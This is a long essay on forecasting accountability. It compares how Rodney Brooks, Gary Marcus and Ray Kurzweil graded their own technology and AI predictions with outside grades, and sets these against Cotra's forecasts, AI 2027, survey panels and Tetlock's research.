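Two of the users' grades need explaining. From 2020, people in Chandler, Arizona, could hail a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat, and few of them would have cared that Chandler is officially a suburb. The users' grade for delivery vehicles is undecidable, because it depends on whether a pizza counts as a package and a trial counts as a service. Brooks wrote in January 2022 that no driverless vehicles were delivering packages anywhere, but in April 2021 Domino's had begun delivering pizzas in part of Houston with a driverless vehicle made by the start-up Nuro.

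The hit rates exclude dates that are open, undecidable or not yet due, and the one Brooks put under "hemming and hawing". The freeway lane prediction counts as a miss in his own column because he changed its colour from green to the one for "too optimistic".

| | Brooks's grades | Strict reading | Users' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET dates | 15 of 17 (88%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| BY dates | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2.5 of 4 (63%) | 3.5 of 5 (70%) |
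| All | 19 of 22 (86%) | 13.5 of 16 (84%) | 12.5 of 16 (78%) |
| Grades that differ from Brooks's | – | 12 of 23 | 13 of 23 |

More than half of the grades change under either outside reading, though five of those changes only postpone calls that were made early. The hit rate barely changes under the strict reading because the changes partly cancel out. A strict grader denies Brooks credit for his prediction about the popular press but gives him credit for those about the freeway lane and the conversational agent, which he had graded more harshly than his wording required.

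The NET rate is high whichever rule a grader uses, and arguably it should be higher. The count includes NET 2032, which failed early, but excludes the later NET dates that have not failed so far. Without NET 2032, the strict rate is 11 out of 11. Brooks could reach the same figure by applying the profitability test from his 2018 post.

But eleven hits out of eleven would be weak evidence of skill, because the two lane predictions would succeed or fail together and nobody was trying to build either lane. The BY dates are a harder test, and Brooks does worse on them in both outside readings. There are only five, and he published the one for 2017 after its deadline. Without it, the strict rate falls to 1.5 out of 3.

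### Was he "a little too optimistic"?

Brooks concluded in January 2026 that his predictions had held up well but that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". As with his dates for home robots, he must have been treating NET dates as estimates rather than lower limits.

The eleven NET dates that held under the strict reading can also be judged as estimates of when the events would happen. Five of the events happened within about two years after their dates: the first restricted robotaxi service, robotaxis in ten cities, the decline of the Turing test, a chatbot with a memory and, if language models count, the next big thing. Brooks has recorded no example of the other six, which are the two freeway lanes, the delivery vehicles, the self-parking garage and the two robot demonstrations.

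"A little" is too mild for some of these, because Brooks's summary averages large errors in opposite directions. Electric cars would have to more than triple their share of sales to reach the level he had said was possible from 2027, and he now calls that date "wildly optimistic". He thinks robots that care for the elderly are "much, much further away" than 2028. But Waymo's service in San Francisco and fluent language models both came sooner than he expected. In spaceflight, too, he now considers his Mars dates far too early but did not foresee that SpaceX's Falcon 9 would go from 46 launches to 582 in eight years.

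Brooks's own comments suggest that he was too optimistic where progress depended on people who had little reason to act, and too pessimistic where one rich company could go ahead on existing streets. Nobody worked on the freeway lanes and self-parking garages he had expected. He had also expected governments and other funders to pay for basic research on elder care, but in July 2026 he wrote that this had not happened. Waymo needed neither new lanes nor the agreement of other companies, and its parent company could pay for years of losses.

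Money doesn't guarantee success, as the billions spent on flying taxis show. But a reader correcting Brooks's remaining dates should check who is working on each prediction before moving them all later. By that test, the date most likely to be too late is NET 2035, for driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village and Cambridgeport. Waymo has the money and motive to attempt this, though it would still have to cope with northern winters.

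## How self-grades compare with outside grades

Grading Brooks's predictions by their 2018 wording instead of his own verdicts lowers his hit rate only slightly, from 86 to 84 per cent. Few outsiders have tried anything similar, and no claim-by-claim audit of his tables by somebody else has come to light. Habryka regraded seven of Marcus's predictions for 2024, and in 2026 two language models graded more than two thousand claims from Marcus's newsletter. The best measurement of how far self-grades can differ from outside grades concerns the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who marked himself 86 per cent correct on predictions for which volunteers gave him 42 per cent or less.

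### Language models grade Marcus

In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026), Dave Goldblatt analyzed the 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022 and extracted 2,218 claims that he considered testable. Claude and ChatGPT scored the claims separately against the evidence as of 2 March 2026, and Goldblatt reconciled the results. He concluded that Marcus was "more right than wrong" where the evidence could be checked, and that Marcus's best claims were specific and technical.

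This method has an advantage over Marcus's own reviews because Marcus did not choose the claims. It also gives separate results for each subject instead of a single score. In the Hacker News discussion of the dataset, copied on frontpage, Goldblatt reported that 57 per cent of 120 claims about hallucinations were rated as supported, while 41 per cent of 63 claims about a bubble were rated as contradicted. He said the evidence went most strongly against the claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, which Marcus made increasingly often as the contradictions accumulated.

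But no human checked the verdicts. The ChatGPT run relied on documents from AI companies, which are unlikely to confirm criticism of their own products. Goldblatt took his main figures from the Claude run, which stored a verdict for each claim but no reasons or sources. One reader picked out a claim Claude had marked as supported, that Tesla's product names mislead customers and may cause deaths. Goldblatt answered that there is evidence for it, including investigations by safety regulators, but agreed that the dataset contains none of it: "Right now it's just 'Claude said so.'" He called the result closer to a "structured first draft" than a final verdict.

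Many of the claims were also not worth grading. Another reader found "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand" among those marked as supported. Claims like this raise the share of supported claims without testing Marcus's foresight. Several readers complained that Marcus is usually right that language models make mistakes, but much less reliable in the conclusions he draws from that. One suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true claim would earn less credit if Marcus had used it to support a false one.

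Using two models instead of one offers little protection. In 2026 the fact-checking company Lenz gave the same claims to several leading models and found that pairs of models agreed on only 53 to 75 per cent of them. The two that agreed most often shared a base model. Goldblatt said his two runs agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security flaws, and differed on borderline ones. He could have tested the verdicts with fairly little work by asking people to grade a random sample. A sample of 200 claims would have been enough to estimate the share of supported claims to within about seven percentage points.

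### Corrected examples and uncorrected faults

Other critics have revisited the mistakes Marcus found in language models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander (2022) argued that most of the flaws on Marcus's lists had quickly disappeared in later versions of GPT. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, Benjamin Todd (2025) reran some of Marcus's examples on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which made none of the mistakes.

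Marcus had already answered this kind of criticism in his reply to Alexander, *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He conceded that developers had fixed some of the failures he and Ernest Davis had published nearly two years earlier. But he said the general problems remained, and called his and Davis's track record "remarkably good".

Both men could be right, because Alexander was grading Marcus's examples of model mistakes and Marcus was grading his own diagnosis. The examples are much easier to grade. But if they are all that counts, Marcus's record will get worse with every new model, since developers can correct known mistakes and those corrections can't be undone. The diagnosis lasts longer partly because Marcus didn't say which mistakes would have to disappear for him to abandon it. An outside grader should therefore count a corrected example against Marcus only if he had said that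 models of this type could not get it right.

### How bloggers and the press treat the scorecards

Many people have read Brooks's scorecards, but few have checked his grades. Hacker News users left 185 comments on the January 2025 edition, according to a list of earlier threads in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*. They argued about remote assistance and quantum computing, which tested individual predictions, but nobody seems to have checked the full tables. Other posts, such as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) and *Rodney Brooks Prediction Scorecard for 2023* (2023), mainly introduce Brooks and describe his categories.

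*Worth Reading* (2021), on the networking blog ipSpace, invited readers to "guess who was right" and added that Brooks hadn't been too pessimistic so far. But in the review it recommended, Brooks had admitted to being too pessimistic about investors. The blogger could have caught the error by checking the tables. It probably came from Brooks's own summary paragraph, which was out of date and still counted no red dates.

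Hiltzik's columns in the *Los Angeles Times* have given the scorecards their largest audience. According to Slashdot's summary, *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots*, his January 2023 column described most of the predictions as "spot-on" and reported Brooks's admission that hype had made him too optimistic. A year later Hiltzik wrote that they had "held up very well". He cited Brooks's career as a reason to listen to him and called him "sufficiently independent-minded to call out hype". Brooks's career and independence are good reasons to take his forecasts seriously, but they don't show whether his grades are accurate.

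A columnist could have tested at least one of these self-grades without technical knowledge. The good grade Brooks gave himself for the "next big thing" in AI conflicted with what he had written on the same blog two years earlier, and a reporter could have asked him what had changed.

Journalists questioned Kurzweil's grades. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* called scoring his predictions "a difficult and contentious exercise". According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp of *Forbes* found that most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were wrong.

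Skeptics sometimes face less scrutiny. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* criticizes *Vanity Fair* for asking Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, only one question about his failed predictions, which the software engineer Dan Luu had checked in detail. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* concludes that Zitron was wrong on "roughly everything". For example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Luu cites company accounts showing that Meta's revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025 and 30 per cent in the first half of 2026.

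Luu chose which claims to grade, and his verdict on Zitron doesn't extend to Brooks or Marcus. But he presented each claim with its evidence and disclosed his own investments, so readers can dispute his grades one at a time. They can't do that with Goldblatt's dataset or the newspaper columns on Brooks.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil, who argues that information technology improves exponentially, made detailed predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 of them and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He added the first two groups to get 127 out of 147, or 86 per cent. In an earlier count, reported by IEEE Spectrum, he had found only 108 predictions in the book and put 102 of them in those two groups.

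Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI forecasting, then organised an independent test. *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* describes how he divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit. Eighteen people offered and nine took part. They rated statements on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. One volunteer rated all 172 and another only ten. Together they made 531 assessments, about three per statement. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, so nobody could choose statements they already had opinions about.

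Armstrong gave Kurzweil's predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true. Volunteers had to read words such as "many" and "routinely" as someone in 1999 would have, and they could not give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt. But they also could not mark a prediction down for being trivial, so "Computers will get faster" would have counted as true.

A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia made 204 assessments under almost the same instructions. Its members chose which statements to assess, and those giving a second opinion could see the first, so their grades are less independent. Armstrong (2013) reported both sets of results in *Assessing Kurzweil*.

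| Grader | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong | In between or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% | 13% |

Kurzweil's grade was 44 percentage points higher than one group's and 56 higher than the other's. Armstrong split the text into more statements than Kurzweil did, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Even if all 25 extra statements had been false, Kurzweil's 127 hits would still have been 74 per cent of the 172 total.

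The outside graders also disagreed with one another. The two groups' scores were 12 points apart, and Armstrong, who graded ten random statements, found five of them true to some extent. Averaging the results by volunteer instead of by assessment made little difference, so the person who rated every statement did not determine the outcome. Kurzweil's true score could be 30, 42 or 50 per cent on these figures, but all three are far below his self-grade of 86.

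A good forecaster can still get a low outside grade. Many of Kurzweil's statements were specific, and in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh considered his predictions surprisingly good but his assessment of them very inaccurate. His longer-range predictions did worse. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong divided the book's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and volunteers judged more than half of them strongly wrong.

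Luu gave Kurzweil a much lower grade. In *Futurist predictions*, he checked a Wikipedia list that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited to support the 86 per cent figure, and found 7 per cent of it accurate. Luu graded alone and strictly, and he did not use Armstrong's statements, so his result can't confirm the size of the gap between Kurzweil's own grade and the volunteers'. The difference between Luu's 7 per cent and the volunteers' 42 per cent is a reason not to rely on any single outside grader.

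### Why authors grade themselves more kindly

Other forecasters besides Kurzweil have given themselves high grades. The futurist Andy Hines, in Andy Hinesight's *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, judged 66 per cent of his own forecasts correct and another 22 per cent essentially correct. He also thought Kurzweil's grades were sound apart from a few quibbles.

An author can raise his score by choosing what a prediction means after he knows the outcome. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He argued that these devices are personal and are computers, and that "commonly" does not mean "always". Each argument is defensible, but few readers in 1999 would have taken "embedded in clothing" to include a phone in a pocket.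 He had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. He conceded that they were not yet common in all chips, but pointed out that they were common in image sensors, a much smaller category.

Brooks made the same kind of choice when he decided that "beyond deep learning" could describe a deep neural network. He could have done this honestly, because a forecaster who remembers what he was worried about in 2018 will naturally look for an event that resembles it. An outside grader has only the wording of the prediction to go on.

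Authors also leave out claims they made elsewhere, which affects the score most when the list is short. Marcus's score for 2024 drops from 100 to 83 per cent if a grader adds two predictions he discussed in the same review. Brooks's tables don't include his dismissal of GPT-3 in 2021, but adding that miss would lower his own hit rate only from 86 to 83 per cent, because he has many more graded dates.

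Easy predictions raise the outside grade as well as the self-grade. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one hit out of two even though intelligent roads were not in use. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent and attributed this largely to very conservative predictions. If a list consists mostly of safe predictions, its author and his critics will give it similar grades. A small gap is therefore evidence that the author graded fairly, but not that he made difficult predictions.

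How an author groups predictions can also affect the score. A reader of Armstrong's results imagined four predictions, three of which depend on the first. The author may count four hits if they all come true, but only one miss if the first fails and the others fail as a result.

### The author's knowledge and the critic's hostility

The best defence of self-grading is that the author knows what he meant. This should count for a lot if he explained his meaning before the outcome was known, as Brooks did when he told a reader in 2018 that plug-in hybrids were not electric cars. It can also count if his critics accept the explanation, as one critic did in agreeing that Marcus's prediction about modest profits had never been about chipmakers.

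An author's explanation of a prediction should count for much less if it first appears alongside the grade. Armstrong told his volunteers that predictions are "acts of communication" and have to make sense beforehand, in a way that somebody could take advantage of. Nobody else could have used a prediction that only its author understood. The author's memory may also be wrong, as Marcus's was about how many GPT-4-level models existed in March 2024.

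Outside graders also make mistakes, and some set out to find errors in the forecaster's work. Kurzweil complained that one critic had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest. He was right about that critic, but the complaint doesn't apply to Armstrong, who included the whole set.

Marcus has made similar complaints. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he objected that Newton, a technology journalist, had listed the benefits of AI but barely mentioned harms such as scams and misinformation. He also thought Newton had missed a central point and paid too little attention to Marcus's books and US Senate testimony. A grader should take the complaint about misreading seriously, but the books and testimony don't affect whether a prediction came true. Hostility may also make Marcus harder to correct. A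 commenter under Todd's post wrote that he is willing to admit a mistake when somebody points it out without attacking him.

Graders can also be unfair through carelessness. Armstrong's readers pointed out that volunteers who didn't know about the latest products might mark a prediction false after it had come true. Volunteers might also mistake an unclear prediction for a different claim, which would probably be false, since most random claims about future technology are. Both errors would have lowered Kurzweil's score.

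Careless grading usually helps a skeptic. A grader who has never heard of Waymo's service in San Francisco will think that Brooks's "no earlier than 2032" prediction still holds. A grader who misreads a "no earlier than" prediction will probably still be grading a claim that something has not happened, and most such claims are true. Low grades for Brooks and Marcus therefore tend to come from graders who are hostile or well informed.

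### The size of the gap for Brooks and Marcus

Kurzweil's gap of 44 to 56 points doesn't necessarily apply to the two skeptics. He predicted that many new things would happen within ten years, and he could stretch words such as "common" to cover early products. Most of Brooks's dated predictions hold as long as something has not happened yet, which leaves much less to argue about.

| List | Self-grade | Outside grade | Gap in points |
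|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 | 86% | 30–42% | 44 to 56 |
| Brooks's dates for cars, robots and AI | 86% | 78–84% | 2 to 8 |
| Marcus's seven predictions for 2024 | 100% | 46% | 54 |
| Marcus's high-confidence predictions for 2025 | 94% | 76–100% | −6 to 18 |

The outside grade for Brooks is a range because it depends on whether his dates are judged by their 2018 wording or by what ordinary users would say. The grade for Marcus's 2025 list is a range because four predictions are undecidable and could be counted as wrong or right.

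For Brooks, the evidence supports a gap of less than ten points between his own grades and outside grades. The gap is small partly because he sometimes marks himself down unnecessarily, as he did with the freeway lanes and the conversational agent. It is wider, at 10 to 17 points, for the few BY dates, where he had to decide whether an event had happened.

The gap between Marcus's own grades and outside grades varies greatly from one list to the other. The 54-point gap for 2024 is based on seven short predictions and one grader, who expected faster progress than Marcus did. The 2025 predictions were mostly worded more safely, so there was less to dispute. Across both lists, Marcus gave himself 23 out of 24, or 96 per cent. The outside grades total between 16.25 and 20.25, or 68 to 84 per cent, a gap of roughly 11 to 28 points.

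Even that range covers only predictions that Marcus chose to score. He hasn't published a grade for the eight lower-confidence predictions on his 2025 list, on which he did worse, or an overall grade for the thousands of claims in his newsletter.

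## What these lists do and do not do for accountability

The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) describes accountability in terms of who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Brooks and Marcus answer to their readers for whether their predictions come true. They write the rules themselves and, apart from Marcus's bet with Brundage, risk little more than embarrassment when they are wrong.

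Some forecasters who expect faster progress have used stricter methods. Ajeya Cotra graded her forecasts for 2025 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

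| | Brooks | Marcus | Cotra | AI Futures Project | Survey panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text left unaltered | Yes, though his copies contain slips | Apparently | One forecast reworded | Yes, with an error in a graph disclosed | Questions yes; some starting figures updated |
| Promised review | Every January until 2050 | No promise, but yearly so far | At the end of 2026 | During 2026 | Part of the survey |
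| Criteria fixed beforehand | For some rows | Rarely | For 2025; loosely for the 2026 tasks | For the numbers | Yes |
| Stated probabilities | None | Three tiers, for 2025 only | Yes | None in the scenario | Yes, for yes-or-no questions |
| Outside judge | None | Only for his bet | For 2025 | None | Yes |
| Baseline | Carmakers' promises | Musk's forecasts | 420 other forecasters | The survey, for some questions | Figures at the time of the forecast |
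| Something at stake | Reputation and business | Reputation, subscriptions and a bet | Reputation | Reputation | A place in the ranking |

Brooks does best on the features that need patience. In July 2026 he also promised to discuss his five newer predictions every year until 1 January 2037, a longer commitment than any of the others has made. He and Marcus do worst on probabilities, which they could easily add.

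Years of grading haven't made either man's predictions more precise. Brooks's 2018 list gave a date for each event, but most of his newer predictions describe a general direction for the next ten years. Marcus sorted his predictions for 2025 by confidence but didn't do so for 2026.

### Cotra's forecasts

Cotra registered eleven forecasts in the survey on 13 December 2024. The forecasting group Sage ran the survey and decided the outcomes, so she couldn't choose a convenient reading of a question once she knew the answer. She could otherwise have done so on revenue, where she had misread a question about three companies' annualised December revenue as one about their total revenue for 2025. The total came out close to her forecast of $17 billion, but the annualised December figure was far higher. She decided that the misreading didn't excuse her, because she had probably just multiplied the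 2024 figure that Sage supplied, which was already annualised.

She still came third among the 421 forecasters, according to Epoch AI. Counting exact hits could hardly have ranked the forecasters, since few people predict a revenue figure or a test score exactly. It would also have hidden the direction of her errors. She predicted too high on benchmarks and too low on revenue, whereas the usual warning is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate practical use.

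For 2026 she gave ranges as well as best guesses. Her median for the same companies' annualised revenue in December is $110 billion, with a 20 per cent chance of less than $60 billion and a 20 per cent chance of more than $300 billion. She also gave a 0.5 per cent chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of AI during the year, which is a way for a forecaster to warn of a disaster without predicting it.

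Cotra also chose ten tasks, five easier and five harder. She gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of managing each easier task by the end of 2026, and about a 20 per cent chance for each harder one. She reviewed the tasks in Planned Obsolescence (2026) in August, five months before the deadline.

| Field | 80 per cent task | August verdict | 20 per cent task | August verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
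| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not done, but on track | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
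| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous, but done "in spirit" |

If her probabilities are right, four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by the end of the year. By August, about three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones were done. If AI manages the short film by December and nothing else changes, the total will match what her probabilities implied. Yet she judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. A year-end count can't show this, because it doesn't record whether a task was completed in May or December.

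Her August review also has weaknesses. Cotra was the judge this time, and she left much of the work to two AI models, Fable and Sol, whose assessments of the birthday party differed. She also quoted the Slay the Spire forecast in different words. In the January version on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI has to match a top player, while the August version specifies a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is probably easier.

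Cotra pointed out another problem with fixing criteria beforehand. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. A precise list may therefore make AI look more capable than it is in ordinary work, while a vague list like Marcus's lets a skeptic say that the real test is still to come.

### AI 2027 at about two-thirds speed

The AI Futures Project estimated that events in 2025 as a whole moved at roughly 65 per cent of the pace in its scenario.

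OpenAI's valuation shows what this adds to a verdict of right or wrong. The company was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion in June, and OpenAI's did so by October. A prediction of "by June" would be graded wrong, as it would if the valuation had never risen. The rise took about six months instead of two, so it happened at about a third of the predicted pace.

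Other errors had different causes. The scenario overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research when it was published, which was before METR released a trial in which open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. Its authors' estimate of the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what the scenario had assumed for the beginning of the year. A hit count would have recorded one miss without showing that the forecast's starting estimate was too high. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

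The overall figure depends on how the authors combined their results. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The average of the individual predictions was 75 per cent, and the median was 84 per cent. The authors preferred to average by category, which gave 58 to 66 per cent, because they didn't want computing power to dominate. This lowered their scenario's score, so they can't have chosen the method to flatter themselves.

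They also used the result to revise their forecast. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But the 65 per cent covers only 2025, and Cotra's August review suggests that progress in 2026 was faster than even she had expected.

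The scenario's descriptive claims were harder to grade, and its authors graded these themselves too. They marked most of them as accurate, using phrases such as "fairly accurate" and "broadly accurate", but admitted that one passage was already true when they wrote it. They also conceded that the race among American companies was closer than they had predicted, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine. One reader asked how they could grade this without saying which company was ahead.

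### What a panel and a crowd add

The survey's median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the panel expected 62 per cent and the best model reached 82. The panel also expected $16 billion in revenue, about half the actual figure. It thought 2 per cent of Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem, about three times the share who did.

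The panel's forecasts about OpenAI's risk ratings show how a count of hits can mislead. Three of these questions resolved, all as "yes".

| Would OpenAI raise its risk level for ... ? | Median forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.12 |

The median was on the right side of 50 per cent on two of three questions, but its Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent on every question would have produced. An outside judge can't resolve a question that depends on a company's own documents if the company changes them. Nobody could resolve a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

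Epoch AI also compared people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. One-year scores, including Marcus's, are therefore weak evidence of who is right about when such machines will arrive.

At the end of his list for 2025, Marcus invited a comparison with a crowd by telling readers that the forecasting site Metaculus was setting up a page for his predictions. Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* shows odds that forecasters gave after he had published the list, so they may have known more than he did. Marcus had predicted with high confidence that AGI would not arrive in 2025 and that AI would replace less than a tenth of the workforce. The forecasters gave AGI a 4 per cent chance of arriving that year and his workforce prediction a 99.9 per cent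 chance of being right, so they learned nothing new from either prediction.

He disagreed with the crowd much more in his lowest tier. Metaculus forecasters gave a 75 per cent chance that a "GPT-5 level" model would appear, and only a 19 per cent chance of a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part. Both of Marcus's predictions were probably right. If those grades stand, he was most informative where he was least sure, but his score of sixteen out of seventeen leaves out both of them. (The crowd may also have expected a more lenient judge on GPT-5.)

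### Does accountability make forecasters more accurate?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years testing expert judgement. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger.

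The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. The experts were also overconfident. Events they gave a 90 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time, Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. He adds that people generally expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term.

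These findings support the skeptics' habit of predicting delay, at least over a year or two. They also make the habit less impressive, since following a simple rule would produce the same predictions. Tetlock found that the worst forecasters tended to explain everything with one big idea and to call events "certain" or "impossible". Brooks and Marcus each rely heavily on one idea, but their hit rates don't refute Tetlock's finding because, unlike his experts, they chose their own questions.

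Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) later tested accountability directly in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. They studied 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament with up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They trained the participants in the three main groups and assigned them at random. One group was accountable only for its accuracy, another for its method, and a hybrid group for both equally. The researchers scored method partly from how people worked and partly from other forecasters' ratings of their reasoning.

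| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.41 |
| Method | 0.33 |
| Method and accuracy | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.28 |

(These scores add the squared errors for every possible answer, so they run from 0 to 2, and someone who always said 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question would get 0.5.)

The group held accountable for accuracy did best, and its lead over the group held accountable for method grew during the tournament. Among individual forecasters, however, the two groups' scores differed by only about 0.02. The score for people who weren't held accountable is also a less reliable comparison, because the researchers recruited them separately and didn't train them.

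Brooks and Marcus also answer for results, but they get much less practice. Participants who answered for accuracy received scores about three times a month, roughly thirty times over the tournament. Brooks has graded 22 of his dates on cars, robots and AI in more than eight years. Participants also couldn't write the questions or decide the outcomes. The experiment is a good argument for frequent scoring by somebody else, but it doesn't show that grading yourself once a year improves your judgement.

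It also gives readers a reason not to judge forecasters by their explanations. Forecasters in the method group were more persuasive, as readers changed their own forecasts after seeing 10.6 per cent of that group's comments, compared with 8.2 per cent of the accuracy group's. But those changes helped no more than the ones the accuracy group prompted. Brooks's essays on robot hands and deployment are unusually clear, so readers could easily give his dates more credit than the record supports.

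Accountability for results also has drawbacks. In the laboratory experiments in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, people accountable for their method followed the prescribed rule too closely, while people accountable for results departed from it too often. A forecaster who revises a sound method after every unlucky miss is also departing from it too often.

People also tend to choose the standard that suits them. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reports that partisans prefer to judge people they distrust by results, with no excuses, and to make allowances for people they trust. Marcus, for instance, holds Musk to the date in a forecast, but when Habryka graded seven of Marcus's predictions, Marcus asked for a fair look at his whole record back to 1998.

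### Caution, surprises and unchecked promises

A list of things that won't happen rewards caution, and it can leave out the most important events of the year. But few forecasters of any kind foresee large surprises. Gardner and Tetlock point to *The Economist*'s forecasts for 2011, which contained no hint of the Arab uprisings, the Japanese tsunami or the killing of Osama bin Laden. They knew of nobody who had correctly predicted any of the three.

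The survey panel, too, was surprised by revenue, although its members were unusually optimistic about AI. The survey had asked about revenue, so the surprise lowered their scores. Marcus had made no prediction about it, so his score was unaffected. Brooks's scorecard for January 2026 includes a section called "What Has Surprised Me, And That I Missed 8 Years Ago". It is honest of him to list these surprises, but he keeps them separate from his coloured dates, so they don't count as errors.

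A list can include riskier predictions. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions a year, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018, a strict hit rate of 48 per cent. The report grades its own predictions, but it publishes a reason for every verdict. It argues that "Predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing." By its own account, its worst recent miss was the skeptical prediction that investment in humanoid robots would fall away.

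A low hit rate doesn't prove that a list is informative, since bad forecasters have low hit rates too. But the misses here help readers see which of the authors' forecasts to discount. The authors scored 75 per cent on products and company behaviour, with half credit for partial hits, and 38 per cent each on investment and geopolitics.

The best defence of the skeptics' lists is that they check promises nobody else checks. Gardner and Tetlock write that companies and governments spend huge sums on forecasts but rarely measure their accuracy. They give the example of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who found during the Second World War that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

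Carmakers had little reason to publish a tally of their failed dates for self-driving cars, but Brooks published one every year. Hiltzik used Brooks's scorecard to put the "relentless promises" of technology promoters into perspective for newspaper readers. Many of those readers had probably heard the promises but never seen a forecasting site, so a prediction that gave Metaculus users no new information could still be a useful correction for them.

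This defence justifies publishing the lists but not treating them as evidence of skill. It is also stronger for Brooks's early dates, which contradicted the stated plans of a whole industry, than for Marcus's predictions that known faults would persist.

Lists that record only one kind of error also keep the argument going. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, write that critics blame intelligence agencies for false alarms at one time and missed threats at another. They recommend performance measures that opposing sides can both trust. Skeptics' lists mostly record false alarms by enthusiasts, who can answer with examples of progress that skeptics missed. To settle anything, each side would have to make predictions that could count against it and let somebody else grade them.

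Even a self-appointed grader can make disputes easier to settle by stating in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for its grades of eight predictions from a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. If Brooks had done the same when grading whether language models were the "next big thing", readers would know what could change his mind.

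### A skeptical prediction in full

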